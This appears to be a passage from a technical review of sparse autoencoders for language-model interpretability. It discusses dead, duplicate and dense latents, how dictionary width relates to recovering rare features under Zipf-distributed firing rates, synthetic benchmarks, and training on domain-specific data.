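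An auxiliary loss trains latents on whatever reconstruction error remains, not specifically on rare features. Missing rare features can contribute so little to that error that a revived latent would mostly learn from badly reconstructed common features. The TopK SAEs in the table above had an auxiliary loss and still ended with up to 1,723 dead latents. Choi and colleagues do not list one for iSAE, which may partly explain its much higher dead-latent counts.

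Other designs avoid dead latents without this loss. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's runs, matching pursuit SAEs never had dead latents, and ReLU SAEs had none as long as the L1 penalty increased gradually at the start of training. But the matching pursuit SAEs did have duplicate latents, so their lack of dead ones is little evidence that they learned good features.

### Dead latents from an offset in the activations

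Latents can also die when all features are equally common. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* attributes many dead latents to a large constant offset in the activations. Before the nonlinearity, a latent with encoder direction w receives

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ),

where μ is the mean activation. The first term is the same for every sample. If it is very negative, no sample can bring the total above zero, so the latent is dead before training starts. If it is very positive, the latent fires on everything. The severity depends on γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random initial directions, the expected share of latents that can never exceed zero is

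Φ(−C/γ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 samples. The share approaches one half as γ grows. TopK adds a second cause of death, since a latent with a positive input can still lose every competition to latents better aligned with the mean.

In synthetic data with a controlled offset and equal firing rates, the number of dead latents rose steadily with γ, closely matching the formula. Across 454 combinations of real models and layers, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents that could never exceed zero at the start of training and 0.89 with the share that TopK never selected. The auxiliary loss helped latents that TopK didn't select, but not those whose input was always negative. Subtracting the mean from the activations before training lowered the initial dead share from 83% to nearly zero on the protein model ESM3, and from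 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3.

Heavy-tailed rates can create an offset too, because very common features add nearly the same vector to every sample. With 12,288 features, raising Choi and colleagues' exponent from 0 to 1.0 raises γ from about 0.07 to 0.5, mostly because clipping leaves six features always on. This is still too low to matter at the start of training, since the formula predicts less than one dead latent among 12,288 until γ reaches about 1.1. The offset is therefore unlikely to explain the 1,723 dead TopK latents.

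The same paper identifies another cause that fits a long tail better. If a few directions contain most of the variance, most latents cannot rank in the top k even after centring. In that Zipf setting, a feature that fires on half the samples adds about 0.30 to the variance along its own direction, five times the average per dimension. The paper's remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations to equal variance in every direction. Training on raw, centred and whitened versions of the same Zipf data would show how much each cause contributes. Whitening also changes the planted directions, so the experimenter must transform them the same way before matching.

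### Duplicates and agreement between runs

Choi and colleagues count duplicates by grouping the living latents so that every pair in a group has a cosine similarity above a threshold. They count all latents in groups of two or more and average the count over thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Latents that correctly learn different features would not be counted, because random planted directions practically never have cosine similarities this high. Even among 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the expected number of pairs above 0.6 is far below one.

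Matching pursuit had the most duplicate latents. It had at most 51 when all features fired at equal rates, but hundreds or thousands at an exponent of 1.0.

| Latents | Duplicates | Agreement between runs | Match with planted directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 780 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 6,144 | 1,490 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 9,216 | 1,906 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 12,288 | 2,217 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

The last two columns are mean matched cosines. Separate runs converged on many of the same wrong directions, as they did at an exponent of 0.7. A sensible first step in finding out why would be to compare those directions with the mean activation and with sums of the most common features.

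Duplicate latents can inflate agreement between runs because copies in one run have many copies to match in another. Choi and colleagues measured this on real activations, using a version of ConSDL without its penalty on similar latents. Removing duplicates at a threshold of 0.6 lowered agreement from 0.85 to 0.78 on the image model CLIP and from 0.84 to 0.79 on Pythia-160M. Agreement is therefore more informative after removing duplicates, though this does not correct for wrong directions that are distinct and recur across runs.

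The firing table separates two kinds of duplicates. In a TopK SAE, near-copies tend to fire together, using two of the k places for one feature. In matching pursuit, they should fire on different samples, because little remains along one copy's direction once the algorithm has subtracted the other's contribution. Each copy then has low recall, but their combined recall is high. ConSDL's penalty reduced the duplicates on CLIP from 5,564 to one, but it applies only to similar latents that are active on the same sample, so it would not affect copies that fire on different samples. For those, an experimenter could penalise similarity between all pairs of latents, or merge the copies after training and reassign the spare latents.

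### Dense latents that track something common

Dense latents look suspicious because an SAE is supposed to be sparse. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether they are artefacts of training. They took the latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, removed their subspace from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents. Dense latents therefore seem to reflect something in the activations.

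Sun and colleagues found that some dense latents track position in a sentence or paragraph, some track part of speech, and some promote words that start with a particular letter. Others regulate how uncertain the model's next-word prediction is.

Some dense latents are harder to classify because their meaning seems to change with the text. When a language model judged the effects of steering with these latents, it rated 2% to 5% of the results unclear when comparing them with examples from the same text, but 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. The retraining experiment shows that dense latents have a source in the activations, but it doesn't show that each one tracks a single fixed feature.

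With synthetic data, we can check directly whether a dense latent is correct. A latent that fires on a third of samples may correctly track one planted feature with a rate of 0.33. It may also respond to 200 independent features with rates of 0.002 each, since 33% of samples contain at least one of them. Both latents fire equally often, but the first has a cosine near 1 with one planted feature, while the second has low cosines with 200. The first is a correct result of heavy-tailed rates and needs no remedy. The second merges many features, and a lower target L0 or a stronger sparsity penalty is a reasonable first step.

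F1 is a poor guide to dense latents. If a feature fires on 40% of samples, a latent that fires on every sample has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57. The correlation between the latent's activations and the feature's is more reliable. It is also the only useful firing score for a feature that is always on after clipping, because that feature varies only in magnitude.

If a common feature has no latent, the SAE's offset may contain it instead. In Chanin and colleagues' case with independent features, the offset contained the untracked feature at a magnitude of 0.2, equal to the feature's firing rate. This contribution can be large for a head feature but is negligible for one with a rate of 0.0005. An experimenter should therefore compare the offset with the planted directions before calling a common feature missed.

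A latent can also represent a very common feature with the opposite sign. Sun and colleagues found that most latents firing on more than 30% of tokens had a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. In synthetic data, a single reversed latent could be enough to represent a feature. If a feature fires on 90% of samples, an SAE can add the feature to its offset and use a reversed latent to cancel it on the other 10%, so the latent fires far less often. Signed cosines, which are otherwise the safer choice, would count this feature as missed, but a strong negative correlation between the latent and the feature would reveal it.

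None of the synthetic tests discussed here varies the highest rate on its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso multiply all rates by the same factor, and Choi and colleagues vary the exponent, which changes the head and the tail together. A direct experiment would keep the tail fixed and raise one feature's rate from 0.1 to 0.9. With the log-normal magnitudes of Choi and colleagues, the feature's contribution to the variance peaks at a rate of about 0.53, so a dedicated latent helps an SAE most near that rate and less as the rate approaches 1.

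## How wide a dictionary must be before rare features appear

An SAE with fewer latents than planted features cannot give every feature its own latent, however well it trains. The features' firing rates determine how much the missing features affect the usual scores and how much wider the dictionary must be to reach a feature of a given rarity.

### One latent per feature, commonest first

Suppose that training works perfectly, so that each of the w latents reproduces one planted feature and together they cover the w most frequent features. The SAE then leaves out this share of all firings:

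Σ pᵢ over the ranks above w, divided by Σ pᵢ over all ranks.

Choi and colleagues' largest generator has 12,288 features and a target L0 of 60. They always gave their SAEs one latent per feature, but the same formula shows what an ideal dictionary with only 3,072 latents would miss.

| Zipf exponent a | Firings left out | Explained variance | Latents needed to cover 90% of firings |
|---|---|---|---|
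| 0 | 75% | 0.25 | 11,060 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.49 | 9,970 |
| 0.7 | 36% | 0.62 | 8,820 |
| 1.0 | 16% | 0.79 | 5,230 |

At a = 1.0, the sum of 1/r over ranks 3,073 to 12,288 is about 1.386. Multiplying by C = 6.004 gives 8.3 missed firings per sample, which is 16% of the true L0 of 51.3. Without clipping, the share would be 1.386/9.994, or 14%.

The ideal SAE lacks the same 9,216 features in every row, three quarters of the total. The shortage is obvious from the explained variance of 0.25 when rates are equal, but at a = 1.0 the explained variance is 0.79, which could easily be mistaken for a good result.

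The ratio of latents to features is therefore a poor measure of how narrow a dictionary is. For exponents below 1, the missed share is roughly 1 − (w/m)^(1−a), so it depends on the exponent a as well as the ratio w/m. At a = 1.0 it also depends on the number of features in the generator. With 12 million features and a quarter as many latents, the missed share before clipping would be only 8%.

The same reasoning gives the width at which a particular feature should appear. Under a Zipf law p = C r^(−a), a feature with rate p has rank

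r = (C/p)^(1/a),

and an ideal dictionary needs that many latents to include it. A feature ten times rarer needs 10^(1/a) times the width, which is 100 times at a = 0.5, ten times at a = 1.0 and about six times at a = 1.3.

### When one feature takes several latents

The ideal case assumes that a second latent for the same feature is useless. That may be false in a real model, where some features seem to occupy several dimensions. The days of the week, for instance, might lie on a circle, and an SAE can reconstruct a circle more accurately or more sparsely by covering it with many latents that each fire on a short arc. Michaud and colleagues adapted a model of neural-network scaling to work out how using many latents for one feature affects rare features.

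They assume that each latent represents only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then a sum over features, Σ pᵢ L(nᵢ), where nᵢ is the number of latents for feature i and the nᵢ add up to w. They also assume that the loss per feature falls as L(n) = n^(−b). When b is small, the loss keeps falling slowly as a feature gets more latents, even if it already has many.

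At the best allocation, one more latent must lower the loss by the same amount wherever it goes. Its benefit for feature i is b pᵢ nᵢ^(−b−1), and setting this equal across features gives

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+b)).

With Zipf rates, nᵢ falls as i^(−γ), where γ = a/(1+b). If the SAE finds D features and the last of them gets about one latent, then nᵢ = (D/i)^γ and

w = D^γ Σ i^(−γ), with i running from 1 to D.

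If a is below 1 + b, the sum grows as D^(1−γ)/(1−γ). The two powers of D combine to give D ≈ (1 − γ) w for wide dictionaries, so the number of features found grows in proportion to the width but can be much smaller than it. At a = 1.0 and b = 0.2, a very wide SAE finds about one feature for every six latents.

If a exceeds 1 + b, the sum approaches a constant and D grows only as w^((1+b)/a). At a = 1.5 and b = 0.2 the exponent is 0.8, so once the dictionary is wide, making it ten times wider yields 10^0.8 ≈ 6.3 times as many features. Solving the sum directly for 10,000 latents gives about 550 features, and about 2,700 of those latents go to the most frequent feature.

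The loss keeps falling as a power of the width in this regime too, so it can't be used to detect the problem. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, only the most frequent feature had a slowly falling loss curve, and the rates had an exponent of 1.5. When b was small enough, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

### Which regime the measurements suggest

The required width depends on b as well as a. Michaud and colleagues estimated b by training SAEs on single synthetic features. They found that b was about 0.05 for points on the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions, and the higher-dimensional spheres could take at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature fired with varying strength, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. They consider varying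 strength more realistic, so this result is the best argument against the slow regime, but they leave the question open.

With b = 0.05, the slow regime begins at a = 1.05, inside the range of plausible exponents given earlier. The latents' firing rates provide a further check. If n latents divide a feature's firings evenly, each fires at a rate of p/n. In the example with a = 1.5 and b = 0.2, all 10,000 latents would have firing rates within a factor of five of each other, but in real dictionaries the rates differ by factors of thousands.

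In the linear regime, the same calculation gives latent rates that follow a power law with exponent

ab/(1 + b − a),

which is below 1 exactly when a is below 1. The slopes of 0.57 and 0.74 from Gemma Scope therefore suggest the linear regime, even if many of its latents share features. This argument assumes that all features have the same loss curve. It would not rule out a few very common features that each use a large block of latents.

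Direct evidence of such blocks is weak. Latents that cover the same small region should point in nearly the same direction, but Michaud and colleagues found no large group of near-identical directions in Gemma Scope. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours never fired in over 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not dividing up a feature.

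Features planted as single directions should not produce the slow regime. One latent with the right direction can reproduce every magnitude of its feature, so a second adds nothing. The loss drops in a single step, as if b were infinite, and the number of features found should equal the width until every feature has a latent. An experimenter can check this by training SAEs of several widths on one generator and counting the features with a one-to-one cosine above 0.8. If features fire independently and overlap little, a count well below the width means that training has failed and left latents duplicated, dead or pointing in mixed directions.

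The check is less clear when planted features form a hierarchy. A latent for a frequent combination of parent and child reduces the number of active latents, so under a sparsity limit even the best possible solution can include one. Peng and colleagues call such combinations molecules. They prove a version of their recovery guarantee for families of one parent and two children, where each family needs three latents. A dictionary of width w is then guaranteed to recover only families that are common enough compared with all families ranked beyond w/3.

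### Width experiments by Song and colleagues

Song and colleagues used their two-phase generator to produce data with long-tailed feature frequencies. They trained TopK SAEs with 80, 160, 1,000 and 10,000 latents on this data, with three runs at each width. For each pair of latents matched between runs, they compared the cosine similarity with the lower of the two firing rates.

With 80 or 160 latents, similarity between runs hardly depended on frequency. With 1,000, frequent latents were clearly more reproducible than rare ones, and with 10,000 this held over a wide range of frequencies. Song and colleagues attribute the change to the number of latents each cluster gets. A narrow dictionary has too few latents for nearly every cluster, so even fairly common features come out differently in each run. A wider dictionary has enough for the common clusters but not for the rare ones.

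That explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence about recovery. It compares runs with each other instead of with the planted directions, and Song and colleagues plot the trend without reporting correlation coefficients. Their activations also have only 20 dimensions, so directions can match closely by chance. Using absolute cosines, as they do, a random direction's nearest match has a cosine of about 0.57 among 80 random directions and about 0.76 among 10,000.

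The data also limit what the widest SAE could learn. Each cluster has eight features, so 10,000 latents are enough for 1,250 clusters. The cluster at rank 1,250 appears only about eight times in the 100,000 training examples, with all eight features active each time, so the SAE would have to recover eight directions from about eight mixtures of them. If the magnitudes are independent Gaussian draws, as in the simpler generator of Song and colleagues, even unlimited data would not determine the separate directions, because other sets of eight directions produce the same distribution.

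A smaller experiment by Song and colleagues does use the planted directions, with 800 features in ten clusters and only 80 latents. After matching latents to features, they found that the number of latents per cluster grew as a power of the cluster's probability. The power was 1.34 at a Zipf exponent of 1.0 and ranged from 1.26 to 1.46 across the four Zipf exponents they tried.

The allocation model cannot produce this result, because its power, 1/(1+b), is never above 1. The ideal case does not match it either, because it would give all 80 latents to the 80 features of the most frequent cluster. At an exponent of 1.0, the fitted law gives that cluster about 36 latents and the rarest cluster about two. The SAE therefore favoured frequent features more than the allocation model predicts, but less than the ideal case would.

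Recovery in this narrow setting was poor even without a tail. When all 800 features were equally frequent, direction recovery was 0.74, but a random dictionary would score about 0.68 in so few dimensions. Song and colleagues also tried a dictionary twice as wide as necessary, with 160 latents for 80 equally frequent features. Direction recovery rose to 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77, because several latents fitted the same feature about equally well and different runs produced different sets of them. Low agreement can therefore mean that a dictionary is either too wide or too narrow. Under a long tail, it can be too wide for the frequent features and too narrow for the rare ones at the same time.

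### Narrow or full width in SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features, mainly because SAEs for language models are too narrow as well. A narrow dictionary also gives the SAE an incentive to hedge, and they want the benchmark to keep that incentive because they regard it as the problem a better design should solve.

Of the benchmark's 34 active features per sample, about 25 belong to the most frequent 4,096, so even an ideal SAE with only 4,096 latents leaves about nine unexplained. Testing whether a design learns clean directions despite these unexplained features resembles how SAEs are used on real models. A full-width test cannot show whether a design can do this, because it gives every feature a potential latent. Nobody can match the width to the number of features that precisely for a real model.

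The argument for full width is that a narrow test cannot measure how well a design learns the tail. At 4,096 latents, at least three quarters of the features lack a latent even after perfect training, and Chanin can only assume which ones they are. At 16,384 latents, a missing rare feature must be due to training or to the SAE's design. Vafaii and colleagues could therefore use full-width runs to compare how well methods recover each fifth of the features by frequency, down to the rarest. They based some of their training settings on a publicly released full-width sweep of the benchmark, so the full-width version is already in use.

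Full width is the better starting point for questions about rare features because it removes one possible explanation for a missed feature. The narrow version is more useful for choosing a design to train on a language model. It would be best to run both, and one or two widths in between, since a design that recovers rare features at full width may still mix features badly when it has few latents.

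The target L0 has to change with the width. In the example with 12,288 features and 3,072 latents, the covered features produce 15 firings per sample when all features fire at equal rates and 43 when a = 1.0. In the equal-rate case, keeping the target at 60 would make an ideal TopK SAE activate an average of 45 surplus latents per sample, which could only add false alarms or help reconstruct missing features. If the target stays fixed as the width changes, the experimenter cannot distinguish the effect of width from the effect of a badly chosen L0.

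### Wider dictionaries on language models

The best-known evidence on width and frequency comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained SAEs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Michaud and colleagues summarise its result by saying that SAEs learn features for concepts roughly in order of how often the concepts occur, which is what the ideal case predicts. Even the largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, according to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025).

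*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) describes a similar limit in Anthropic's results for San Francisco, which included features for some neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops or street intersections. It also repeats Anthropic's rule of thumb that a concept present once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary of about a billion features. In the rank formula above, this rule corresponds to a = 1.0 and C = 1. A larger C would put the same concept further down the ranking, so the rule is best read as a proportion, in which a concept ten times rarer needs a dictionary ten times as wide.

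Peng and colleagues provide newer evidence from SAEs of nine widths trained on text-embedding models. If wider dictionaries mainly add rarer features, the features in a narrow dictionary should also appear in all the wider ones. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in each of the five wider SAEs, up to 131,072 latents, where a match means a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Frequent features were more likely to persist.

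They also tested whether single latents could detect known categories in three hierarchies: word prefixes, places and biological species. At every level of each hierarchy, average F1 was highest at one of the two largest widths. Detection of the broad categories generally improved with width too, although one might expect a wider dictionary to replace broad latents with narrower ones.

One exception shows how an effect of L0 can be mistaken for an effect of width. Detection of words beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved again at the largest widths. Peng and colleagues had used 32 active latents in the smallest SAEs and 128 in the largest. When they gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared.

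These results support the rough rule that features appear in order of frequency, but they cannot show how many rare features are still missing. They come from different kinds of model, so their agreement is encouraging but is not a replication. In their simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more features than their theorem guarantees, which suggests that the guarantee is too conservative for choosing a width.

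### Why width needs more samples

An additional latent can represent a rare feature only if the training data contain enough examples of it. Under a Zipf law with exponent a, the rarest feature in an ideal dictionary of width w has a rate proportional to w^(−a), so the number of samples must grow as w^a to keep that feature's number of firings constant. At a = 1.0, a dictionary ten times as wide needs ten times the data.

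In the generator of Choi and colleagues with 12,288 features and an exponent of 1.0, the feature at rank 3,072 fires about 1,950 times in a million samples, and the last feature fires 489 times. Widening the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 latents on the same samples therefore adds features that each have at least a quarter as many examples as the rarest feature covered before. That is still enough for a good method. In the two-phase generator of Song and colleagues, the added features soon have only a handful of examples each, which would be too few.

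Experimenters often scale the data more slowly than this. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the number of dimensions in their benchmark by some factor, they multiplied the number of training samples by that factor to the power 0.6, to allow for the larger number of SAE parameters. If the same rule were applied to width, a dictionary ten times as wide would get only four times the data. At a = 1.0, its rarest covered feature would have 60% fewer examples than the narrower dictionary's, though the rule may still be sensible for reconstruction.

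Average scores can hide a shortage of data just as they hide a shortage of latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reproduce much of the functional behaviour of one trained on 500 million, but that features become reliably reproducible only with more data. This is consistent with a long tail of feature frequencies. A feature that fires once per million tokens has about five examples in the smaller set and 500 in the larger, but it contributes almost nothing to reconstruction in either.

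Song and colleagues found the same pattern across frequencies when they trained SAEs on 500 million tokens of Pythia-160M activations and matched latents between runs. Latents that fired more than 26,700 times per million tokens had a mean cosine similarity of 0.96 with their partners, compared with 0.51 for those that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million. The rarer latents still fired roughly 50 to 1,200 times each in the training data. More examples might have made them agree better, but slow learning or competition for latents could also explain the low agreement.

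Without enough data, the extra latents may copy existing ones, stop firing, or, if training repeats the data many times, fit quirks of particular samples. In synthetic tests, experimenters can avoid this by drawing fresh samples from the generator throughout training. In a language model, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens requires an enormous dataset as well as a wide dictionary, since 100 examples would take about 100 billion tokens.

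### Raising the rate by choosing the data

A researcher can train the dictionary on text in which the rare features are more common, instead of widening it. Suppose a feature fires once per million tokens, and only in physics text, which makes up 1% of a collection. Within the physics text it fires once per 10,000 tokens, so 14 million tokens of physics text contain about 1,400 examples, compared with 14 in the same amount of text from the whole collection. The feature also moves up the frequency ranking, because features from other subjects become rare or disappear.

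Peng and colleagues tested a prediction related to frequency order. A dictionary should recover the features that are common in its own training data, so two dictionaries trained on different collections should share the features common in both. Between 26% and 59% of dictionary directions matched across the collections they compared. At most 15% of principal components, which depend much more on the particular data, matched.

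Muhamed and colleagues turned the idea into a method called specialised sparse autoencoders. They start with a few examples from the chosen subject, retrieve similar text from a large collection, and continue training a general SAE on it. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of examples to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text, then fine-tuned an SAE with 16,384 latents for the language model Gemma-2b. The control was the same SAE fine-tuned on general web text.

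The specialised SAE gave a better trade-off between sparsity and the language model's accuracy when its reconstructions replaced the original activations. Its latents also covered a larger share of the rare words in physics papers. The researchers counted a word as covered if it was among the ten that some latent most strongly promoted in the model's output, which is only indirect evidence that the latent detects the corresponding concept.

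Their second test is more relevant to width. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, then tried to remove its reliance on gender by switching off SAE latents. The table gives the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of profession and gender.

| SAE | 32,768 latents | Cut to 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 48.6% |
| Fine-tuned on retrieved biographies | 88.5% | 78.8% |

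A specialised SAE with 4,096 latents thus did slightly better than a general one eight times as wide. However, the comparison unfairly favours specialisation, because the researchers made the narrow general SAE by keeping the first 4,096 latents without retraining it. Fine-tuning it on general text would have been a fairer control. At full width, most of the advantage also disappeared when they retrained the classifier after switching off latents, leaving 89.5% against 89.0%.

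Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss so that the worst-reconstructed samples count more. For N samples with losses Lⱼ, they minimise

(1/t) log((1/N) Σ e^(t Lⱼ)),

which approaches the largest loss in the batch as t grows. In a small language model, this lowered the reconstruction error on rare words at the cost of a slightly higher average error. It may work less well on planted features. If about 60 independent features are active in each sample, the worst-reconstructed sample is often just one with unusually many or unusually strong features, and not one that contains a rare feature.

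*Resurrecting the Salmon* goes further and argues for training on a chosen domain from the start. Its SAEs, trained on medical text, learned medical features that were more specific and more interpretable than Gemma Scope's. The paper also concludes that a reasonably sized dictionary can learn all the features a domain needs, because little variance remains unexplained. The coverage example gives a reason to doubt this, since at an exponent of 1.0 an ideal dictionary can cover 90% of firings and still lack about 7,000 of 12,288 features. A narrower domain may well have fewer features, but a small remaining error does not prove that the SAE has found them all.

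An SAE trained on chosen data also has lower precision on ordinary text, where the features are rare again. In the earlier precision example, lowering the feature's rate from 5% to 0.05% of samples reduced precision from 0.98 to 0.32. A synthetic test of specialised training should therefore raise the rates of a chosen group of planted features during training, but measure precision at their original rates.
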